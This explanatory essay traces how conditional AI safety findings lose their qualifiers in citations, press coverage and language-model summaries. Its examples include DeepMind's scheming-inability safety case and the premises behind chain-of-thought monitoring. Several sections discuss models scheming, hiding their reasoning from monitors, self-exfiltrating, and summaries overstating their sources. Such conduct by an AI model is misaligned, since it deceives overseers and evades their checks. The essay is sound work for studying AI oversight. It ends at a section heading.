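# How conditional AI safety findings come to be cited as unconditional

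## What a conditional safety claim says, and what changes when its condition is dropped

A conditional safety claim states that an AI system is safe, or that a safeguard works, provided that certain conditions hold. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim is roughly that the model, when deployed inside the company under ordinary oversight, is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). It also covers the model's immediate successors for four months. It rests on the premise that a model can do such harm only if it has both top human-level stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation, and on tests in which Gemini fell short. Without its conditions, the claim becomes that the model could not cause severe harm.

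Both versions appear in DeepMind's paper, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The long version is in the body of the paper, and the short one is at the top of the diagram that lays out the argument. The short version claims that a model X in a deployment Y "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", where misaligned means that its goals differ from those its developers intended.

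| Part of the claim | Body of the paper | Top of the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Model X" |
| Setting | Internal deployment | "Deployment Y" |
| Harm | Severe harm via scheming | Severe harm |
| Date | Immediate successors, within four months | None |
| Degree of confidence | "Almost certainly incapable" | "Could not" |
| Premises | Severe harm takes both stealth and situational awareness, and the tests measure them | Left to the claims beneath |

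As the reviewers understood it, DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They also found the long version vague in places, and a reader cannot check whether a condition holds without knowing what it covers. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant the laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that engineers attach to it.

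### The documents and the technical terms

DeepMind's argument is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers developed the form in fields such as aerospace, rail and nuclear power. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. Twelve leading AI companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, safeguards and known risks.

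Two safeguards come up repeatedly in these documents. The first is chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers train reasoning models, a type of language model, to work through a task at length in writing before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an automated monitor read the CoT and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's misbehaviour from its CoT. The second safeguard is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) to detect a property such as deception.

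### Five kinds of condition

A condition, premise or assumption is something that must be true for a claim to follow. A qualifier is a word or phrase that limits how certain or general the claim is, such as "almost certainly". Conditions in AI safety research mostly concern the scope of the tests, the adversary, how the model computes, how developers trained it, and how long the result holds.

The most familiar condition is the scope of the tests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives a simple case in which a system that passes 299 trials without a failure has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1%. This holds only if the trials are independent of one another and come from the same range of situations that the system will meet in use. Test tasks for advanced models often don't meet these requirements. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged DeepMind's stealth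 tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Accuracy figures for probes are conditional in the same way.

The case for reading a chain of thought depends on the model's architecture and training. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which have to pass a long series of reasoning steps through written text at some point because they have no other way to carry an intermediate result back to their earlier layers. Researchers are exploring designs that do their long reasoning in internal numbers instead, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such a model might not need to write down any of its reasoning. Training matters because if developers reward the chain of thought itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, it may reflect less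 faithfully how the model reaches its decisions.

Claims about misuse assume a particular adversary. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a template for a safety case on cyberattacks. One of the template's main claims is that, in any realistic setting, the AI system would not help attackers who use conventional methods. Whether that is true depends on which attackers the claim is meant to cover. The paper's checklist of possible doubts includes insiders, persistent attackers with little skill, and sophisticated groups with undisclosed AI tools of their own. For a monitor, the adversary may be the model itself, and a monitor that catches careless misbehaviour may miss a model that is trying to evade it.

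The period matters because models change, and developers want some of those changes. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model is more useful when it better understands its own situation, so DeepMind's engineers could be expected to work on the same abilities that the safety case relies on the model lacking. DeepMind set a four-month limit but didn't tie it to any measurable sign that the case had expired.

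In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that AI safety cases most commonly rest on conditional claims with empirical support. They distinguish claims that assert safety outright from claims that hold only within stated limits, such as the claim that a system is safe when its inputs are text-only and come from internal sources and its users are authorised employees. Even their example of an outright claim, that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved business environments, specifies a task and a setting. The two types therefore differ largely in how many conditions the claim states.

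### Three ways to lose a condition

A writer can drop the condition from a safety claim without intending to mislead. Vishwarupe and colleagues give a typical example of such a claim, that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on HarmBench, a benchmark with its own set of prompts. Without "on HarmBench", the sentence becomes a claim about harmful prompts in general. They also distinguish descriptive claims (the model gets a certain score on this benchmark) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release). A writer who moves from the descriptive claim to the normative one can easily omit the benchmark's name.

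A writer can also keep every condition but strengthen the qualifier. Changing "almost certainly incapable" to "could not" removes the stated doubt. If the harm is severe enough, the small remaining chance of it may be what a decision-maker most needs to know about.

In the last kind of failure, the condition stays in the text but is no longer true. DeepMind published its paper in May 2025, so a four-month limit counted from that month ran out in September 2025. Someone who cites the paper in 2026 as evidence about a newer Gemini model may quote it accurately, time limit included, and still be relying on an expired claim. Comparing the quotation with the original would not reveal the problem, so the reader has to check which model the citation is about and whether the time limit has passed.

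### What the missing condition is worth

The size of the loss depends on how likely the conditions are to hold and on what happens if they do not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for catastrophic risks. An expert who calculates a very small chance of disaster, they argued, has really calculated the chance of disaster given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Their formula carries over to safety claims. Let S stand for "the system is safe in the sense claimed" and A for "all the conditions hold", and let P(S|A) be the probability of S given A. Then:

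P(S) = P(S|A)P(A) + P(S|not A)(1 − P(A))

A conditional claim supplies P(S|A) and nothing else on the right-hand side. A reader who forgets the condition takes that number for P(S).

Suppose a study finds a 0.99 probability that a system is safe (S) if five assumptions all hold (A), so P(S|A) = 0.99. If the assumptions are independent and each is 90% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The result alone then guarantees only that P(S) is at least 0.99 × 0.59, or about 0.58, rather than the headline figure of 0.99.

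The true figure may be much higher, because the system may be safe even if a premise is false. A model whose chain of thought has stopped reflecting its reasoning may still have no tendency to misbehave, or another safeguard may catch it when it does. If the system would be safe half the time with a premise broken, P(S) is 0.79. At 90% it is 0.95, and if the premises make no difference it is 0.99, the figure claimed. A broken premise removes a reason to believe the system is safe, and the study usually has no data on how safe the system is without that premise.

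Ord and colleagues call this unknown part a grey area. They consider the objection that extra uncertainty could lower a risk as easily as raise it, which is true of middling estimates but not of extreme ones, because nearly every value that could replace an extreme estimate lies on the same side of it. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that catastrophe follows if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The same reasoning applies to claims of impossibility. An event with zero probability given A can still have an overall probability above zero, because A may be false.

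The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies the same reasoning to an argument that the Large Hadron Collider had a one in 10²⁰ chance of causing a disaster. Someone who is 99% sure that the argument is sound can lower their own estimate of that chance by at most a factor of 100.

### Independence is a premise too

Multiplying the five 0.9s together is valid only if the premises are independent, as they were in the example. Real premises are often correlated. A developer who starts rewarding the chain of thought for looking harmless may undermine both the premise that the text reflects the model's reasoning and the premise that the model is not hiding anything. If we know only that each of the five premises is 90% likely, the probability that all five hold can be anywhere from 0.5, if no two ever fail at once, to 0.9, if they always fail together. The guaranteed minimum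 for P(S) then ranges from about 0.50 to 0.89.

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) explains that analysts often assume quantities are independent because they estimated them separately or took them from different sources. More careful methods exist. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety cases, permits multiplying confidence in the supporting claims where those claims are independent. It also offers a cautious alternative, adding up the doubts, so that five doubts of 0.1 total 0.5 and leave a minimum confidence of 0.5. Ord and colleagues instead multiply the probability that a theory is adequate by the probability that a model is adequate given the theory.

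Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried both multiplying confidence values and adding up doubts on one part of the cyberattack case, the claim that people would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. With values chosen for illustration, multiplication gave an overall confidence of 0.2, while the doubts added up to more than 1, so the minimum confidence was zero. This part of the case has seven components, and both methods required about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. The researchers doubted that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about future events.

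Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can make a safety claim look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on its structure. If a claim needs every premise to hold, and the premises tend to fail together, the claim is more likely to hold than multiplying their probabilities suggests. If it relies on backups, the same tendency makes it less likely to hold. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% if they are independent, and as many as 10% if they miss the same ones. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured this overlap on 18,000 tasks, using two copies of one language model, the first of which handed its work to the second. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap significantly. They describe the independence assumption as "routinely stated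 and rarely tested", and say this applies to their own earlier framework, which openly listed it as a condition.

### When a condition may be left out

A writer may drop a condition once somebody has confirmed that it holds in the case at hand. In the formula, a convincing check brings P(A) close to 1, so the second term shrinks towards zero and P(S) approaches P(S|A). Suppose engineers confirm from a model's design that its long reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought, and from the training records that no reward depended on that text. They can then report how well monitoring works for this model without repeating those two conditions, but they still have to name the tests and the adversary.

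Software engineers do something similar under the name Design by Contract. Each component of a program has preconditions, and the component before it guarantees that its output meets them. Bhardwaj and colleagues use such contracts for AI agents and define the guarantee as a probability given that the preconditions hold when a session begins, so someone still has to establish that they do.

A check also covers only the version the engineers examined. Lee and colleagues observe that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. A condition that held one month may therefore fail the next. At most a tenth of the studies in their review linked safety claims to monitoring of the system in operation.

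## Where qualifications are lost between the full paper, the press release, the news report and the machine summary

Many people who use a research finding never read the full paper. They read the abstract, a press release, a news story, a sentence in a later paper or a language model's summary. Each of these is shorter than the paper, so the person or program writing it has to leave something out, which can include the conditions on the finding. Researchers have measured these losses in several of these kinds of text, though most of the evidence comes from medicine rather than AI safety.

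### Inside the paper itself

Authors shorten their own claims before anyone else does. DeepMind put "could not" at the top of its diagram but "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract. An appendix to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists the differences between the two versions. The reviewers also object there that DeepMind suggests the analysis extends to "real deployment" without considering how internal use differs from public release. They considered the phrase "even if it was misaligned" untestable. They added that someone who read only the diagram might think it covers harm from human misuse or automated AI research, which DeepMind treats as separate risks in its safety framework.

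If DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, as the reviewers understood, the diagram makes a different argument from the text. In the text, DeepMind argues that the model lacks certain abilities, while the diagram's wording relies on staff and monitoring systems to catch whatever the model tries. One reviewer noticed this on first reading and asked whether DeepMind was arguing that the model was incapable or that the company could control it.

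The broader claim also has weaker support. DeepMind argues for oversight in a short paragraph, claiming that supervision has historically stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging their company. The reviewers responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change passed through ordinary controls and did severe damage without anyone needing to act covertly.

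The reviewers found DeepMind's paper unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weak points, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the mismatch. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's short public description of the model, cites the safety case and reports that an experimental version did not reach the alert threshold for any dangerous capability. The reviewers could not tell from the published documents whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. Readers can miss this uncertainty too, and it matters because the basis for a release decision and a research exercise call for different standards of evidence.

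*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) compares how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals published by MDPI claim their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI language model, rated the strength of each claim from 1 to 10. In six of the eight journals, including those on healthcare, electronics and agronomy, the discussion had the lowest average score. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same.

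Thelwall wanted to know how a language model would interpret the text, since models now pass findings on to users and often have access only to the abstract. He did not compare the model's ratings with human ones, so his result is better evidence about machine readers than about human readers, and it comes from one model and one publisher. But it fits how authors tend to use the discussion section, where they have room to explain what might be wrong with a result.

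### From the press release to the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) tested whether journalists are to blame for exaggerated science news, as critics often claim. The researchers compared 462 press releases on health-related research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers behind them and 668 news stories about the same findings. They looked for advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about humans based on studies of animals, cells or simulations. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, where "linked to" ranked below "might increase", which ranked below "increases".

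| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, when the release contained it | News stories, when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of stories in each group suggests that between about 70% and 86% of the exaggerated stories, depending on the type of exaggeration, followed a university press release that already exaggerated. Journalists also added some exaggeration of their own. Sumner and colleagues cite an earlier study of randomised trials in which only four of 41 news stories had a favourable slant that the paper's abstract lacked.

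The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. For example, a reporter might have interviewed the same enthusiastic scientist who helped with the release. The researchers also judged each release against its paper, so a release that repeated a paper's own overstatement counted as accurate. The true rates of exaggeration are therefore probably higher.

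The study found little sign that exaggeration in press releases attracts more news coverage. Among releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The gap was similar for the other two types of exaggeration. Each gap was small enough to be chance, but the confidence intervals were wide enough to include an increase of 20 percentage points or more. Caveats did not appear to deter journalists either. They were rare, but 69% of releases with a caveat about a causal claim led to news, compared with 51% of those without.

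In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported that these overstatements became less common after the study. The title uses "following", and the order of events alone supports no stronger claim, because other pressures on press offices may have contributed to the reduction.

### From one paper to later citations

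Specialists also lose the conditions attached to a finding. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a one-paragraph letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick about addiction to opioid painkillers. They examined the records of 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one such drug, and found four well-documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it. Hospital staff controlled the doses, and the letter had no data on people who take opioids at home for months or years.

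In 2017 the same journal published an analysis by Pamela Leung and colleagues of 608 later articles that cited the letter. About 72% cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and about 81% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. A fact-checker who compared the figure of four in 11,882 with the original would have found no error, but the hospital setting mattered more than the number to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe opioids for chronic back pain.

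The count does not show how the condition disappeared. Some authors may have read the letter and thought the setting unimportant, while others may have copied the claim from an article that had already left out the setting. In the second case, one omission can spread through later papers without anyone else deciding to leave the condition out. The same could happen to a safety finding that other papers cite in one sentence, such as a detector's accuracy on a particular test set.

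### Summaries by language models

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 machine summaries of scientific texts with the originals. The summaries came from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

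The researchers treated a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people without saying how many, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. By this standard, "the treatment is effective" is generalised, while "the treatment was effective in this study" is restricted. In one of their examples, a trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved young patients' blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary left out the dose, the comparison and the period, and described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes.

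Summaries from six of the ten models contained generalised conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised all 100, between 76 and 93 of its summaries contained one, depending on the wording of the request, compared with between 24 and 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Explicitly asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse, and raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 compared with a plain request for a summary.

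Peters and Chin-Yee compared machine summaries with human ones using 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broadly they generalised, but those from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did. According to the study's abstract, the machine summaries were nearly five times more likely than the human ones to contain broad generalisations.

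That wording is stronger than the statistic behind it. The figure of 4.85 is an odds ratio, and odds are the number of cases where something happens divided by the number where it doesn't. For common events, an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the probabilities. In Sumner and colleagues' results, news stories exaggerated causal claims 81% of the time after an exaggerated press release and 18% of the time otherwise, which is 4.5 times as often, but the odds ratio is 20. In a hypothetical case where 30% of the experts' summaries contained a generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about two-thirds of the machine summaries did, a little more than twice the share.

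The comparison counts a change of tense as a generalisation even where no reader would draw a different conclusion from it, and the researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The human writers were specialists addressing other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee note that university press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate, and the British releases from 2011 support this. The comparison therefore shows only that those models generalised more than that digest, which does not establish that machines generalise more than people.

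#### Newer models

The most recent models in that study date from early 2025. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1, on a related fault. They studied changes in how certain a statement sounds, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee studied how widely it applies. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change when a model turns an original text x₀ into a new version x₁ is:

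δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

A positive δ means the new version sounds more certain. The researchers defined the rate of certainty distortion as the share of texts for which δ is not zero. Measuring c directly proved unreliable, so they had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each pair of texts and pick the more certain one. It compared each pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever text comes first.

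The researchers had the models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings, either as a plain paraphrase or in the style of a *New York Times* report. They also had them rewrite 800 sentences from radiology reports, either as a paraphrase or as a simplified version for a patient.

| Model | Scientific finding, paraphrased | Scientific finding, as news | Radiology sentence, paraphrased | Radiology sentence, simplified |
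|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Each figure is the share of outputs in which the certainty changed in either direction. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Every model distorted certainty more when writing in news style. Claude and Gemini tended to use science journalism phrases, such as "scientists have discovered", which present a result as settled. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "we find" and distorted less.

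Repeated paraphrasing can make claims sound still more certain. Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences the first time it paraphrased them, and of 40% after five passes. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A policy brief that relies on a machine summary of another machine summary could therefore be further from the paper than if it relied on only one, though the researchers tested single sentences rather than documents.

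The measurement is uncertain because people often disagree about which of two texts sounds more confident. Agreement among 129 human annotators was low (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human view better than a typical annotator did, which makes it a reasonable judge despite this disagreement.

The two studies also conflict on how to reduce the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, and they recommended it. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest next word, which amounts to the same setting, consistently increased certainty distortion. They also found that some instructions reduced distortion, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely.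 The studies tested different models and measured different faults, so both sets of results may be correct, but neither supports a general rule about settings or instructions.

Evidence on the strongest current models comes from a different task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whether earlier work had already answered a research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted papers and had been open until those papers appeared. The systems described 43 cited papers as almost complete matches for a question. An independent check of the papers found that 34 of those descriptions were wrong, because the cited study differed in several core respects, such as setting, method or outcome.

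When the systems checked the cited papers separately, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 31 of the 34 false matches. They could identify the missing conditions but still left them out of their ordinary answers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it judged 98% of the questions unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made more accurate judgements but had a larger gap between those judgements and their ordinary answers.

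The answers in Zyskind's study were also full of hedges. The systems seldom claimed outright that someone had already answered the question. More often they acknowledged that it was open but described related work as having answered most of it. An answer can therefore be cautious about its conclusion but careless in describing the evidence. Models may also err in the other direction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines whether models summarizing documents with false or controversial claims report those claims at their original strength or quietly weaken, correct or avoid them. If a model silently corrects a claim, the reader doesn't learn what the document claimed.

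### How the summary study was itself reported

Coverage of Peters and Chin-Yee's research shows several of these steps affecting one finding. Utrecht University wrote in its press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, that language models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, given one form of request on 100 medical abstracts. It is the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion (93) minus the number of abstracts that already had one (20). For Claude 2, the difference was minus one.

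"Up to" keeps the sentence from being false but does not show that range. The change from "broader" to "inaccurate" is more serious, because a summary can be broader than its source and still be true, and the researchers had stated that they did not assess whether the broader summaries were true.

News outlets then dropped a different condition, the limit on which summaries were compared with human ones. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely to oversimplify than human experts "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". Only the 600 summaries of full articles were compared with human ones, and none of those 600 came from Llama. Scimex, a news service for journalists, also applied the figure to all 4,900 in *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*.

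This error probably came from the journal abstract, which gives the total of 4,900 and then the five-fold figure, without the number of articles in the human comparison or the models involved. A reporter working from the abstract could not tell which subset the figure applied to. The press release was not the source, since Utrecht University had written that the researchers compared human and machine summaries "of the same texts".

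The subtitle of the Live Science story calls the newest models "especially guilty". Newer models tended to do worse, but ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent in the study, generalised less than most other new models, and no version of Claude differed significantly from the abstracts.

### News that puts the reassuring result last

A news report can also make a safety finding sound worse than it is. In March 2026 Chen, McCarthy and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a study of chain-of-thought controllability, which is a model's ability to shape its written reasoning in ways that would make it harder to monitor. The paper says at the start that monitoring can detect misbehaviour "only if models cannot control what they verbalize".

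OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the form of the reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower case. The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. OpenAI concluded that the models' ability to control their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at present.

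OpenAI attached three conditions to this conclusion. The test measures obedience to instructions as a proxy for whether a model with bad aims of its own could disguise its reasoning. The scores describe current models, and the researchers do not know why they are low or whether they will stay low. Low controllability also does not by itself guarantee that monitoring works, because the chain of thought could become less informative for other reasons.

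Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, opened its report with the possibility that AI systems "may eventually learn to conceal or reshape" their reasoning, and soon afterwards mentioned systems that could "lie" to the tools that check them. It gave the scores correctly, but only after sections on the background, the concept and the models. It also explained that today's models generally cannot manipulate their reasoning reliably. No sentence misstates the study, but a reader who stops after the opening will see a warning about future systems and miss the main result, which was reassuring about current ones.

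Other writers overstated the finding in the opposite direction. On the website GReverse, the headline *OpenAI's CoT-Control Research Reveals AI Models Cannot Hide Their Reasoning Process* (2026) changed "struggle to control" to "cannot hide". Gend's company blog post *CoT-Control* made the same change, with "Can't Hide Their Thinking" in its title, though its first paragraph adds "at least for now". A model that scores 15.4% sometimes succeeds, and a model that fails to write in lower case was not trying to hide its reasoning. OpenAI inferred only that models "might similarly lack the ability" to obscure their reasoning.

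Length alone doesn't explain these differences. Mishra (2026) had about 60 words for *Reasoning models struggle to control chains of thought*, on the news app Inshorts, and still specified "current reasoning models" in the first sentence, but left out that the test was a stand-in for real evasion. These few examples show that writers turned the same published result into a warning and into a guarantee within weeks, but they cannot show how often coverage goes wrong or in which direction.

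### Why qualifiers disappear

James March and Herbert Simon described a process that helps to explain these losses in *Organizations* (1958). In "uncertainty absorption", someone in an organisation draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The recipient cannot easily judge how well the evidence supports it and has to rely on the sender. March and Simon were describing normal practice, since no manager could re-examine every document behind every report. On this account, a finding can lose its conditions whenever it is passed on, even if everyone involved is competent and honest.

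The account fits the diagram in DeepMind's safety case, where readers see a conclusion and must look to the claims beneath it for the premises. It also suggests why a summary's length matters less than one might expect, since a longer summary may still omit what readers would need to disagree with it.

In *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of scientists at work in a biology laboratory, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar sorted scientific statements by how much wording they included about their origin and standing. A claim might begin as "one group has reported that this hormone may have this effect in rats". Later writers cite it as "this hormone has this effect", and eventually they assume it without mentioning it. In Latour and Woolgar's account, a statement becomes a fact when other scientists stop treating it as somebody's claim.

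Dropping a qualification is often justified, because repeating the original doubts would mislead if many laboratories have confirmed the result. Thelwall draws on a distinction between epistemic certainty (how well the evidence supports a claim), linguistic certainty (how strongly authors word it) and social certainty (how widely other researchers accept it). Problems arise when linguistic and social certainty rise but epistemic certainty does not. Each paper that cited Porter and Jick without mentioning that the patients were in hospital made the claim look more established without adding any evidence about patients at home.

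Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, describes how confidence in a claim differs between the people who produce it and those who receive it. The engineers closest to the work knew its weaknesses. People committed to the missiles but not involved in producing the knowledge about them tended to be more confident, while outsiders who opposed the programme were the most doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because uncertainty is lowest in the middle group. He presented it as a rough sketch rather than a measured curve.

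If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI safety, an official or a customer who relies on a safeguard may trust it more than the researchers who tested it do. The pattern would also help explain why one result can lead to both "cannot hide" and a warning about lying, since readers bring different commitments to it. None of the studies of press releases or machine summaries tests this directly, because they compare texts and MacKenzie's claim is about what people believe.

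Language models have no career or institution to protect, so their errors need a further explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest two but tested neither. Models may imitate the scientists and reporters in their training data, who also overgeneralise. Developers also train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer answers that sound confident and widely applicable to ones full of exceptions. Claude's low rates of overgeneralisation count against any simple version of the second explanation, because Anthropic trains its models on human preferences too. The kind of answer raters prefer may matter more than whether developers use ratings.

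A simpler cause, cutting for length, may also contribute. Belem and colleagues point out that removing a hedge makes a sentence shorter. "May", "in this sample" and "over 26 weeks" are among the easiest words to cut, because without them the sentence is still grammatical and still seems to be about the same thing. Nearly every such cut makes the claim stronger or broader. A writer or model trying only to be brief would therefore tend to overstate findings, just as one trying to impress would.

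## Monitoring of models' written reasoning in safety frameworks and policy reports

In July 2025, Korbak and 40 other researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that monitoring a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts, can catch some misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. They wrote as individuals rather than for their employers, and four other prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, endorsed the paper. The paper recommends monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods. Its claim rests on four premises about what models must write down, what they tend to write down, how developers train them and how developers build them.

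### What the monitorability paper assumed

The strongest premise is that models need written reasoning for hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues concluded from the limits of the Transformer design that current systems have the "externalized reasoning property," which means that a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand that text by default.

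The "must" applies only to using the text, not to whether people can understand it, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expected models to reason in ordinary language because they learn from human writing before developers train them to reason. They also stated that needing to use the text doesn't guarantee monitorability, because a model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally.

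The premise is useful for safety only if the worst harms require hard reasoning. The researchers thought this likely for sabotage, or for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, because both require planning and avoiding detection. They left the question open for other harms. An AI system trusted with important tasks might do great damage with one simple action that requires no long reasoning. The premise also weakens as models improve, because a model no longer has to write out the steps of a task it has learned to do internally.

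Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to, and monitors can use this. Korbak and colleagues considered this tendency much less dependable than a need to reason in writing. A model might lose the tendency if it detected that its reasoning was being monitored, or if its developer penalised long chains of thought. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore not strong evidence of safety on tasks that a model can do without writing.

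When reinforcement learning rewards only a model's final answer, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent, so the reasoning may reveal bad intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Rewarding the reasoning directly can remove this advantage, and so can several less obvious practices. Training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning, because the same network weights often produce both. Human raters who can see the chain of thought may prefer answers with nicer-looking reasoning. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks may, over many training runs, end up with models that misbehave only in ways the monitor misses.

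The premise can fail whether or not developers put pressure on the text. If nothing in training rewards legible English, a model may drift away from it as developers do more reinforcement learning.

The architecture premise is that developers will continue to build models that do their long reasoning in language. The hard-task premise depends on it, so a switch to designs that reason in internal numbers would make both premises false. A monitor could then rely only on the model's habits.

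Korbak and colleagues accepted that a developer might be right to give up some monitorability. Their example was a training method that greatly improves a model's behaviour but makes its reasoning slightly harder to monitor.

### OpenAI's tests of the claim

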